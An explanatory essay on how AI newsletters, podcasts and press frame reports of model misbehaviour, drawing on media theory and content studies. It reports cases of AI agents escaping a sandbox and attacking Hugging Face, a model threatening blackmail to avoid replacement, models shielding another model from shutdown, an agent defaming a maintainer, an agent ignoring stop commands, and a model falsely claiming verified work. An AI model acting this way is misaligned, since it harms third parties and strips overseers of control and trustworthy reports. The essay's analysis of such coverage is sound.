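# How daily AI news media report model misbehaviour, and what the reporting does to beliefs about alignment

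## What are the daily AI news media, and what counts as model misbehaviour?

The daily AI news media are the newsletters, podcasts, online shows and press outlets that report on artificial intelligence every working day or nearly every one. They mostly cover products, research and money, but they also report on model misbehaviour. This is conduct by an AI model that its developer did not intend and would not endorse, such as flattering a user, deceiving one, or taking an unauthorised action. Researchers treat such conduct as evidence about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment also means the degree to which a system does this, so a developer might call one model better aligned than another because it follows instructions without taking forbidden shortcuts. Few people read the evidence itself. People more often read a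 few sentences in a newsletter or hear part of a podcast, and what they learn depends a good deal on who made the item and how fast.

An event in July 2026 is a useful example because nearly every kind of outlet covered it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, meaning they could carry out long chains of actions on computers without a person approving each step. They escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain them, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* (2026), this was the first wake-up call about the dangers of AI for many Americans.

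### The outlets

Digest newsletters publish the clearest audience figures, though they do so to sell advertising. The Rundown AI, which explains AI news and tools to professionals, claims 2.1 million subscribers for its weekday newsletter. TLDR AI, which is aimed at engineers and researchers, claims 1.1 million. Fewer people read any one issue. The Rundown's open rate of 54.8% works out at about 1.15 million opens, and it tells the sponsor at the top of the email to expect 900,000 to a million views. *Reach AI buyers where they actually pay attention*, TLDR's page for advertisers, gives TLDR AI a 44% open rate on about a million subscribers, or about 440,000 opens. Even these figures are probably too high, since some mail programs load images automatically, which registers an open even when nobody has looked at the email. The Rundown's click rate is only 2.5%, so nearly everyone who sees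 an item in a digest gets only the summary.

Analytical newsletters are longer and usually weekly. They are included here because they cover the same announcements and digests link to writing of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz publishes numbered weekly round-ups and very long posts on single events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes *Import AI*, which covers research and policy. The programmers' site daily.dev estimates that its issues are usually 1,500 to 3,000 words long. *Transformer* covers the politics of AI.

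The podcasts and daily shows include Dwarkesh Patel's long interviews, *All-In* and *TBPN*. Patel's YouTube channel has more than 1.4 million subscribers. Four venture capitalists host *All-In*, and *TBPN*, which OpenAI bought in the spring of 2026, is a daily programme on technology and markets. Columbia Journalism Review describes these as shows by insiders for insiders, whose debates reached a national audience only that summer.

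In the technology and business press, *The Information* sells subscribers its own reporting and Palazzolo's AI newsletter, *AI Agenda*, which comes out four times a week. *Fortune* has a newsletter called *Eye on AI*. Wire services such as Reuters and the Associated Press supply stories to other outlets, and general newspapers such as *The New York Times* combine wire copy with their own reporting. There is no sound way to rank all these media by audience, because YouTube subscribers, email addresses and newspaper circulation measure different things.

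### How a digest differs from a reported story

A digest writer mostly selects and shortens what other people have published. Dan Ni, who founded TLDR in 2018, has described the business as a repeatable format for picking the best links in a technical field, according to the summary of his interview in Media Empires' *Dan Ni of TLDR on Curating the Paper of Record for Tech*. In *Not Too Long, Must Read*, a profile of Ni for the business magazine *Inc.*, Verger reports that about 30 part-timers write the company's dozen newsletters, and that Ni hires people who work in the industries they cover. He tells them to leave out anything they would not forward to colleagues. TLDR AI has three editors: an investor who used to work at Google, an engineer at Adobe and a member of Anthropic's safeguards staff. In July 2026 TLDR was looking for someone to help curate a new twice-weekly hardware newsletter,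 which it estimated would take about three hours a week.

The issue that TLDR AI (2026) sent on 27 July, for example, has 15 items, not counting advertisements and a job notice. Each has a headline, an estimated reading time and a summary of one to about six sentences. The linked pages would take about two and a half hours to read, but TLDR AI promises readers they can keep up in five minutes. The issue leads with a new Anthropic model. The Hugging Face break-in appears further down, under analysis, with four sentences and a link to a 38-minute post. Those sentences mention the escape, the stolen credentials and the 17,000 actions, but not that the models were taking a hacking test. A reader who did not follow the link could easily have thought that an ordinary product had escaped.

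The Rundown covered the break-in using the same fixed template as its other stories: a one-sentence summary, four bullet points of detail, then a short paragraph headed "Why it matters". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI cyber test escapes the lab* told readers that the models were taking a test, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the training that makes them refuse to carry out cyberattacks. But it described the test, ExploitGym, as an internal exam, when it was a set of tasks that researchers had described in a paper two months before. Directly below the story was an advertisement for software that controls AI agents, laid out in the same template and opening with the same label, "The Rundown:". The newsletter's editorial staff edit the sponsors' copy to fit its style.

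Both newsletters appear every weekday, so their writers can summarise a company's statement but can seldom check it, and they have to get new facts from elsewhere. When the story grew, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI's escaped AIs claim another victim* took its report of the second victim from Reuters, the number of compromised accounts from OpenAI's update and the tally of hostile actions from Hugging Face's timeline. This is acceptable practice, and the item names all three sources, but a digest can be no better than its sources on the day. AINews (2026), a digest for engineers, lists its sources at the top, which for 10 and 11 June were 12 Reddit forums and 544 Twitter accounts.

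A reporter with more time can compare two accounts. Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's account with OpenAI's and listed what remained unknown. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) began by setting out three documents: the ExploitGym paper of 11 May, Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July, made before it knew whose system had attacked it, and OpenAI's admission of 21 July. He was still adding to the post in August. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) returned to the incident in *Eye on AI* on 1 September, after OpenAI had published two technical reports on it.

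Such follow-up is the exception. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto says AI coverage lacks follow-up reporting because newsrooms move on before anyone can answer the questions that take longer. In 2023 Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told the Columbia Journalism Review that coverage of chatbots tended to follow what companies said the technology would do. Digests inherit this habit from their sources and have tighter word limits.

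A podcast interviewer with two hours can go as deep as they like, so what the audience hears about depends on the host's curiosity. In a monologue on the break-in, Patel dwelt on how the agents had turned an internal system into a message board, and compared this to Philip II of Macedon assembling the army that his son would lead into Persia. The Columbia Journalism Review judged that he was less interested in the legal questions. Digests also report what people say on podcasts. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went on podcasts that July and raised the idea of a slowdown, and The Rundown AI reported this as news.

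### What counts as misbehaviour

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after users posted conversations in which the model praised plainly bad ideas. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, after a model refuses to give a user a drug recipe, the user asks for the same recipe as a scene in a novel, and the model writes it out. An unauthorised action, such as the Hugging Face break-in, is a step that an agent takes outside the limits its operators set.

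Headlines tend to describe all three as AI going wrong. One way to distinguish them is to ask who, if anyone, wanted the outcome. In a jailbreak, the user wanted it and worked to get it. The developer is then in something like a contest with an attacker, and the people at risk are whoever the attacker has in mind. Jailbreaks are hard to fit into the definition of alignment, which refers to what developers and users intend, because here the two intend opposite things and the model can satisfy only one of them. Some people therefore count jailbreaks as a security problem rather than an alignment problem. Others reply that a system anyone can persuade to break its rules is not reliably pursuing what its developer intends.

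Flattery appears in ordinary use, without an attacker. Training is a likely source, because developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. The person harmed is usually the user, who may well enjoy the conversation and so never complain. A developer can withdraw the offending version, as OpenAI did, but the ratings used in training still encourage flattery.

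An unauthorised action can produce a result that no human wanted. OpenAI's staff asked for solutions to hacking exercises, and nobody asked for an attack on another company. Unauthorised action is also the only one of the three failures that requires the model to have tools and some skill in using them. A chatbot that can only produce text can flatter users or be jailbroken, but it cannot log in to someone else's server. Preventing unauthorised actions therefore depends at least as much on permissions and containment as on training. Because the remedies differ, news that a developer has "fixed" one of these problems is almost no evidence about the other two.

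Where the conduct took place matters as much as what it was. Elicited behaviour is misbehaviour produced in a test built to provoke it. In a 2025 test, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, with emails implying that an invented engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. A field incident is misbehaviour that affected real users, systems or third parties, whether or not a test was under way. The break-in at Hugging Face is a field incident even though it began in an evaluation, because the servers belonged to a real company. It was not elicited, because OpenAI had built the test to measure hacking skill, and escaping from the test was not part of it. The missing refusals still matter for judging how a model on sale to the public would act, so it is unfortunate when a summary omits them.

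Much elicited behaviour reaches reporters through the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, records that the model claimed to have verified work end to end after running only offline checks. *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*, an issue of Towards AI's weekly newsletter, covered that detail in one sentence. System cards can run past a hundred pages and come out on launch day, so writers on deadline have to choose which findings to report.

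Taken literally, "conduct the developer did not intend" includes every wrong date a model gives, but most people call that an error and reserve "misbehaviour" for conduct such as flattery and deception. The definition also excludes bad conduct that the developer did intend. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic covertly degraded Claude Fable 5 for some uses in AI research, then reversed the policy within about a day after researchers objected. AINews grouped the affair with "model behavior debates", although the model was behaving as Anthropic had planned and the objection was to the company.

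### Agenda-setting and framing

Two ideas from media research help describe how outlets handle such events. Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important. The classic study is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, then compared the answers with how much space and time the voters' news sources had given each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.96. This doesn't establish that coverage shaped the voters' priorities, because editors may have been responding to what voters already cared about. In a digest, a story's position on the page shows its place on the agenda. TLDR AI (2026) filled the headline section of its 24 July issue with four product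 launches, and three days later the break-in was one of 15 items.

Framing concerns how people understand an issue once it has their attention. Robert Entman's *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993) defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, so as to "promote a particular problem definition, causal interpretation, moral evaluation, and/or treatment recommendation". A report can frame an issue by presenting what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame and what to do about it, though it need not do all four.

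Outlets reported the same facts about the break-in but framed them very differently. In its "Why it matters" paragraph, The Rundown AI asked whether containment was keeping pace with what models can do, which presents the break-in as a problem with AI systems in general. Forlini set the victim's detailed report beside seven bullet points from OpenAI, which draws attention to how candid OpenAI was. On *TBPN*, co-host Jordi Hays said that where there is fear there is also a market for solutions, and a listener could come away seeing the break-in as a business opportunity. Most misbehaviour stories use one of five frames: a bug in one product, a signal about safety, a company's negligence, a piece of publicity, or a contest between attackers and defenders. Researchers developed both ideas by studying newspapers and television, and have tested them far less on newsletters and podcasts.

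## What makes one report a bug story and another a safety warning?

A bug story treats misbehaviour as a fault in one product, and a safety warning treats it as evidence about AI systems in general. The same facts can lead to either kind of story. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI published a post explaining why its models had been putting irrelevant goblins, gremlins and other creatures into answers. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* drew on that post and presented the behaviour as an oddity of one product. The Decoder used the same post for an article whose headline granted that the habit might be funny but presented it as a sign of "a deeper problem in AI training".

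### The five frames

Entman illustrated his four functions with American cold war news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their aggression as wrong, and US support for the other side as the remedy. Stories about model misbehaviour can be divided into the same four parts.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | One product behaves wrongly | A fault in its training, design or instructions | The company made a mistake | The company patches or withdraws the product |
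| Safety signal | People may not be able to keep AI systems under control | Training methods that developers only partly understand | Developers are moving faster than they can check | More research and testing, or limits on what developers build and release |
| Negligence | Someone took too little care and others paid for it | A decision, such as skipping a test or granting loose permissions | Whoever decided should answer for it | Lawsuits, fines, duties to supervise and disclose |
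| Publicity | The report of misbehaviour is itself misleading | Somebody gains if the product looks powerful or the company looks responsible | The claim deserves suspicion | Outside checks, or less coverage |
| Security | Attackers can break into a system or turn it to their own ends | Weak defences | The attacker is to blame, and perhaps a careless defender | Patches, access controls, monitoring |

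The scheme is drawn from the coverage as an aid to analysis, and nobody has tested whether two people using it would sort the same stories the same way. Many reports mix frames. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, dismissed the word "rogue" as clickbait but treated that year's agent incidents as serious and reported researchers' calls for a slowdown.

Entman thought that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. Resolve Philly (2022), a journalism organisation, turned his four functions into questions for editors, such as whether a story obscures systemic causes by focusing on personal responsibility, or obscures who is accountable by not mentioning a cause. Both happen in AI coverage, where a story can focus on one careless company and miss a weakness that the whole industry shares, or describe machines escaping control without mentioning the people who switched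 them on.

### The agent and its "controller"

Reporters and commentators have put one incident from February 2026 into nearly all of these frames. An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a free Python software library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wants a human involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Shambaugh told the story on his own blog in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. By 19 February, the security writer Bruce Schneier had linked to Shambaugh's post and a Wall Street Journal article under the heading *Malicious AI* (2026).

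The case next appeared in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for lesser behaviour related to it. They collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and some kind of trouble and included an image or a shared chat. A cheap language model cut these to 183,420. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, the grade for cases where an innocent explanation looks less likely but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source a little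 doubtful. Only the matplotlib case scored 8.

The Guardian covered the study in late March. A Substack post called *Controller Error* quotes its account, in which an agent named Rathbun "tried to shame its human controller" after he blocked it from doing something. *Controller Error* argues that the newspaper got the story backwards and should have reported negligence instead of rebellion, because an operator had set up the agent, walked away and let it defame a stranger.

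The critic is right about the main point. Shambaugh did not run the agent and could do nothing to control it except decline its code. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call him the "human maintainer" and distinguish him from the deployer. The Guardian also wrote that the research had "unearthed" the case, though Shambaugh had publicised it himself more than a month earlier.

Some of the critic's other complaints are weaker. *Controller Error* accuses the reporter of attributing the agent's insults to the researchers, but the quoted paragraph attributes them to a blog the agent wrote. It also accuses the newspaper of turning careful research into fear-mongering, but the researchers themselves used the word "scheming" in their title. They also judged that strategic misalignment, meaning several steps towards a goal nobody had set, explained the matplotlib case better than malicious prompting did.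 The Guardian therefore took the safety-signal frame from the study, although it got the victim wrong.

The mistake matters because an agent that turns against its operator has escaped that person's control, and this agent's operator was exercising hardly any control. The study does include agents that defied their users. One with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated commands to stop. That case would have given a reporter a better example of disobedience, although its score was lower.

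The operator looks negligent, but negligence doesn't explain everything. The person came forward anonymously, described the agent as a social experiment, and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read the post before it went up. But they had been telling the agent "you respond, dont ask me" when people commented on its work, and they left it running for six days afterwards. Its instructions included "Don't stand down." However, the same file also included an instruction not to be an asshole, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was, with no jailbreak and no order to harm anyone. Someone else could easily write a similar file and expect nothing worse than rudeness.

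Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence for autonomy is the agent's activity log, which shows that it published the post eight hours into 59 hours of nonstop work. If the agent did act without direction, the operator may have made trouble predictable by writing combative instructions, or the agent may have gradually rewritten the instructions itself. Shambaugh suspects a bit of both. Much of this depends on the statement of an anonymous person with every reason to play down their own part.

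Each framing leads to a different remedy. According to *Controller Error*, a story about rogue AI suggests restricting capabilities, while a story about an unaccountable operator suggests liability law and rules that tie each agent to a person. Shambaugh wants operator liability, traceable ownership and duties on platforms, but he also describes the episode as misaligned behaviour in the wild, so he uses both frames. Ars Technica withdrew its article about him because an AI tool had made up his quotations. Readers knew whom to blame for that, but not for the agent's behaviour. A commenter on his blog, who was promoting rival software, saw a design fault and proposed that agents hold each post as a draft until a person approves it. Shambaugh also quotes a writer at the security company Aikido, whose advice on running OpenClaw, the software behind the agent, begins with "Don't use it". Shambaugh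 thinks it possible that the operator staged the episode for attention, in which case reporters should have asked for the logs first.

Other reports framed the same study differently through small changes in wording. TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) called the incidents "AI misuse", which suggests that users were at fault, although the scoring rules excluded jailbreaks and misuse by users. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, wrote that chatbots were going rogue and quoted an expert who blamed hyperbolic marketing for riskier uses, combining a safety warning with criticism of the industry. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* stayed closest to the researchers' wording but gave the number of transcripts as 18,000, a tenth of the real figure.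 The OECD's AI incident monitor, which draws on news reports, logged the coverage of nearly 700 incidents as an incident in itself, under the title *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

### When is each frame warranted?

One useful distinction is whether the behaviour was elicited in a test or occurred in the field. Tests like Anthropic's blackmail test can show that a model is able to do something, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it tends to. Shaffer Shane and colleagues repeat the criticism that some tests more or less invite the model to play an evil AI. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent evaluator METR of 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, leaves such tests out. Field incidents are better evidence that a behaviour really occurs, but they are usually less well documented.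 A screenshot on X can be fake, or can omit the instruction that explains the model's behaviour.

How often the misbehaviour happened also matters. The study counted 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise, while the posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. This suggests that misbehaviour became more common, but the researchers don't know how many conversations took place in total, and they acknowledge that wider use of agents or keener reporting could account for the rise. Companies can measure frequency better because they see their own traffic. OpenAI traced most of ChatGPT's goblin mentions to "Nerdy", an optional personality. According to The Decoder, Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

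A report is more likely to be framed as a bug story when the cause is known and the fix works. While OpenAI was training the Nerdy personality, a reward signal scored answers higher if they mentioned creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the signal and filtered the training data. The next model, GPT-5.5, still tended to mention goblins, but according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, it had started training before anyone found the cause, so this doesn't show that the fix failed. It would be much more worrying if the habit returned in a model trained entirely after the fix. Nobody has established the cause in the matplotlib case, so nobody can say what would fix it.

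If other developers' models misbehave in the same way, one company's mistake is a poor explanation. Fortune (2026) reported a working paper from two Californian universities in which researchers gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. All seven, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, which come from three companies, acted to preserve the other model. Because this was a test, it is evidence that the behaviour occurs across models, but not that it is common. Counts of published incidents are a bad way to compare developers. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, most likely because Anthropic publishes more.

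The hardest thing to judge from a news report is whether the behaviour gets worse as models become more capable. Behaviour that fades in better models was probably a bug, but the visible part can fade while the underlying tendency grows. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, lists a July 2026 paper about this problem on its page *Scheming research*. According to the paper, visible misbehaviour was falling in the most advanced models, but the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that developers use on released models made them more inclined to do whatever they believed their grader would reward. A reporter who sees the number of incidents fall can't tell from that alone whether the models are better aligned or better at guessing what the grader will reward.

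These questions mostly separate bugs from safety signals, but the other frames need different questions. For negligence, the question is who could have prevented the harm and knew enough to try. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post named after anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase, warns that blame tends to fall on the nearest employee, who approved a system they did not design and had little power to stop. Rathbun's operator could have switched the agent off at any time, so the charge of negligence is stronger in that case.

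The security frame applies only when there is an attacker. In one of the study's cases, a user came close to being one by talking an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury into sending tokens worth about $270,000, far more than the user had asked for. The matplotlib case has an attacker only if the operator was one. The publicity frame requires somebody who gains from the claim, and it is most plausible where no outsider can check that claim. If a company profits from a frightening finding, that is a good reason to look for a second source, but it doesn't make the finding false.

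### Can a bug also be a warning?

The argument for treating a fixable fault as a safety warning is that its cause may not be confined to one product. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as writing that once training rewards a verbal tic, later training can spread or reinforce it elsewhere. A third of the goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality. These mentions hurt nobody, but developers also use rewards to teach models honesty and caution. If the effects of rewarding creature metaphors can spread unintentionally and go unexplained through several model releases, so could the effects of a reward that happens to favour deceiving the user, and deception would be harder to spot. The same argument applies to sycophancy. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare tracking minor incidents to near-miss reporting in aviation, which catches weaknesses before they cause deaths.

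But nearly every fault in a trained model has some cause in its training, so that argument would justify a warning about all of them. A warning is informative only if it is more likely to appear when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose 10 in every 100 faults are serious, meaning that they reveal a general weakness. If a newsletter issues a warning about all 100, a reader who sees one should still put the chance that the fault is serious at 10%. If it flags eight of the 10 serious faults and only nine of the other 90, the chance rises to eight in 17, or nearly half. The selective newsletter misses two serious faults, but readers can learn something from its warnings.

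The aviation comparison is also incomplete, because airlines know how many flights they operate, whereas the study has no total number of conversations to compare with its 698 incidents. The researchers concede that there is no clear boundary between a model that is bad at following instructions and one that is pursuing different goals.

The objection works against reports that treat every fault as a portent, but less well against a report that names a general weakness and gives readers a way to check for it. "AI is out of control" doesn't meet that standard, but "Rewards given in one setting can change behaviour in others" does, because researchers can look for the same effect with other rewards and in other companies' models. The Decoder's article comes fairly close, because it explains how a feedback loop in training spread the habit beyond Nerdy. However, the goblin evidence all comes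 from one company, so "a deeper problem in AI training" is still more of a hypothesis than a finding.

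## What do studies of thousands of AI news stories show?

The goblin and matplotlib stories illustrate the frames but can't show how common each one is. To find that out, researchers would need a content analysis, in which they answer the same questions about every article in a large sample and count the answers. In most recent studies, a language model does much of the reading, and the researchers check a small part of its work by hand. Nobody has yet counted the five frames this way. Existing studies measure simpler things, such as whom reporters quote and whether an article makes AI look good or bad.

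### Company news before ChatGPT

The most quoted figures are from Britain in 2018. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, examined eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products (from running shoes to sex robots), announcements or initiatives. Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as governments. About one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

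The Oxford Martin School's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gave the 33% as the share of articles that relied on industry sources, but Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* gives it as the share of unique sources. If Nielsen is right, two-thirds of the people and organisations cited came from outside the industry, though no other group was as large. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company said it would solve, which is stronger evidence than the 33% figure that coverage was uncritical.

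Other early studies mostly reached similar conclusions. Nielsen cites a Canadian report that found few critical voices in established media, and a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was favourable to AI and treated it as an economic story. But *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites a 2017 analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage from before chatbots, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for healthcare.

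### More danger after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared AI coverage in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The researchers then used software to label the "semantic frames" in every sentence that mentioned AI. A semantic frame, unlike a frame in Entman's sense, is the type of situation that a word brings to mind. For example, "warn" brings to mind somebody giving a warning about something.

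The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some of this rise may simply reflect more mentions of AI per article (11.8 on average, up from 8.8), since each mention is another chance for a danger-related word to appear nearby. But danger-related frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, which more mentions alone wouldn't explain.

Danger words can also appear in good news, as when a bank uses AI to catch fraud, so two people read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period, to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One said it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud and other abuse, where a person misuses a model that is working normally. The share about vague threats, with no indication of what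 might go wrong, roughly doubled to between 28% and 31%. Readers learn little from either kind of sentence about whether models do what their developers intend.

Sentences that describe AI as thinking, knowing or speaking rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.22% to 2.33%. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that reporters had begun to use the term "AI" in a wider range of contexts.

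### Is American coverage unusually fearful?

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tried to separate fear of AI from the general negativity of the news. They collected 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and 9 September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI, and the other 4,000 came up in the same search but were mainly about something else. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote a one-sentence moral for each article, reduced it to keywords and rated the tone.

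North American morals featured scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed more often than morals elsewhere, and progress and cooperation less often. The models rated 33.1% of North American AI articles as negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions, but they rated 40.8% of the comparison articles as negative. North American AI articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, and this gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers adjusted for tone. They conclude that a habit of negative reporting largely explains the caution.

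That conclusion is too strong. In the published prompts for rating tone, the researchers asked a model how the story represented AI, and they describe using the same ratings for the comparison articles. Some of those articles mentioned AI only in passing, and the search also picked up false matches such as Air India. It is hard to know how a model would answer that question about an article on an airline. It may well have rated the mood of the whole story, which the comparison needs, although it wasn't asked to.

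The tone rating and the cautionary moral also partly measure the same thing, because an article that warns readers about AI will usually represent AI negatively. Adjusting for tone therefore removes some of the caution that the researchers set out to explain. The fall from 15.1 to 5.0 points shows that negative tone and caution go together, but not that American newspapers would be equally negative about any subject. Piper and Pearman acknowledge in their limitations that this kind of analysis can't establish causes. Their "cautionary" keywords are also broad, including trust, transparency and security.

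The evidence for the regional difference itself is stronger. The 5.0-point gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when the researchers left out each newspaper in turn. They cite a 2025 comparison of 12 countries by Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues, which used different methods and also found North American coverage relatively negative. Still, one of the two newspapers that represent China is the state-run *China Daily*, so part of the gap may reflect how free reporters are to criticise a technology their government promotes.

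### Which risks get covered?

Counts of the risks in the news don't support the complaint that AI coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots", which Nielsen reports many computer scientists and technologists make in private. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 31,252 articles from the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o picked out the 12,385 that reported some harm from AI, summarised each harm and sorted it into one of seven categories. An article could count towards several categories.

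Among the American articles that reported harm, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental damage and 31.1% covered malicious use. "AI system safety, failures and limitations", the category closest to misbehaviour, appeared in 20.0%. Only about 40% of all articles in the study reported any harm, so this category appeared in roughly 8% of American AI coverage, if American outlets reported harm about as often as the rest. In the same team's *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which used a larger sample from 27 countries, existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks.

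Even the 8% isn't a count of misbehaviour stories, because the category covers both systems that are too weak for their job and systems that are dangerously capable. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about weak systems, for example how easily people could break ChatGPT's crude guardrails, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about the dangers of capable ones, including human extinction. A story about a flattering chatbot might be filed under human-computer interaction, the least covered category, which includes relying on AI too much. A jailbreak that helped a criminal would probably count as malicious use. Misbehaviour stories are therefore spread across at least three categories, and nobody can work out a total from the published figures.

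The sample also leaves out outlets that charge readers. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had links to, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls or sign-up pages. Ryazanov and colleagues also excluded subscription sites, but three of Piper and Pearman's four North American newspapers are *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, so the studies describe rather different parts of the American press.

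### Why some studies find hype and others find fear

The results on tone look contradictory. Two of the studies below are more recent than those above. One, *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, is a preprint about headlines. The other is by Carma, a company that sells media monitoring, and Middle East AI News summarises it in *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. The German figures come from a 2025 review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*.

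| Study | Texts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German study, in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* | 2,240 articles, three newspapers | 2016–2021 | 86% positive |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 400 sentences with danger-related frames, 18 free sites | May 2022–May 2023 | AI is the danger in about a third before ChatGPT and two-thirds after |
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 AI articles, 12 outlets | January 2022–September 2024 | 33.1% negative in North America, 12.8–14.7% elsewhere |
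| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024–July 2025 | 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative |
| Carma, in Middle East AI News | 12,000 articles, 500 outlets | 2025 | 57% positive |

Timing explains part of the difference. The very positive German figure is from before ChatGPT, and the jump in coverage of danger came just after it. But the two latest samples lean positive, so coverage didn't simply get darker after that. The choice of articles also matters. Two of the five main themes in the headline study were investment and market forecasts, and a headline about Nvidia's share price is unlikely to have an alarmed tone. Carma's 500 outlets are spread around the world, and Piper and Pearman's results suggest that coverage is more positive outside North America.

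A bigger reason is that coverage can be both uncritical and negative. Brennen and Nielsen looked at what prompted a story and whom it cited, not its tone. If a newspaper reports a chief executive's warning about superintelligence and asks nobody else, the article is both frightening and uncritical. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of frames about warnings tripled after ChatGPT's release, while quoted statements and references to leaders became more common. In Carma's 2025 sample, chief executives were the most visible group of commentators and the most consistently positive. Stories about misbehaviour can easily be both frightening and uncritical, since the company that made the model is often the source of the alarming finding.

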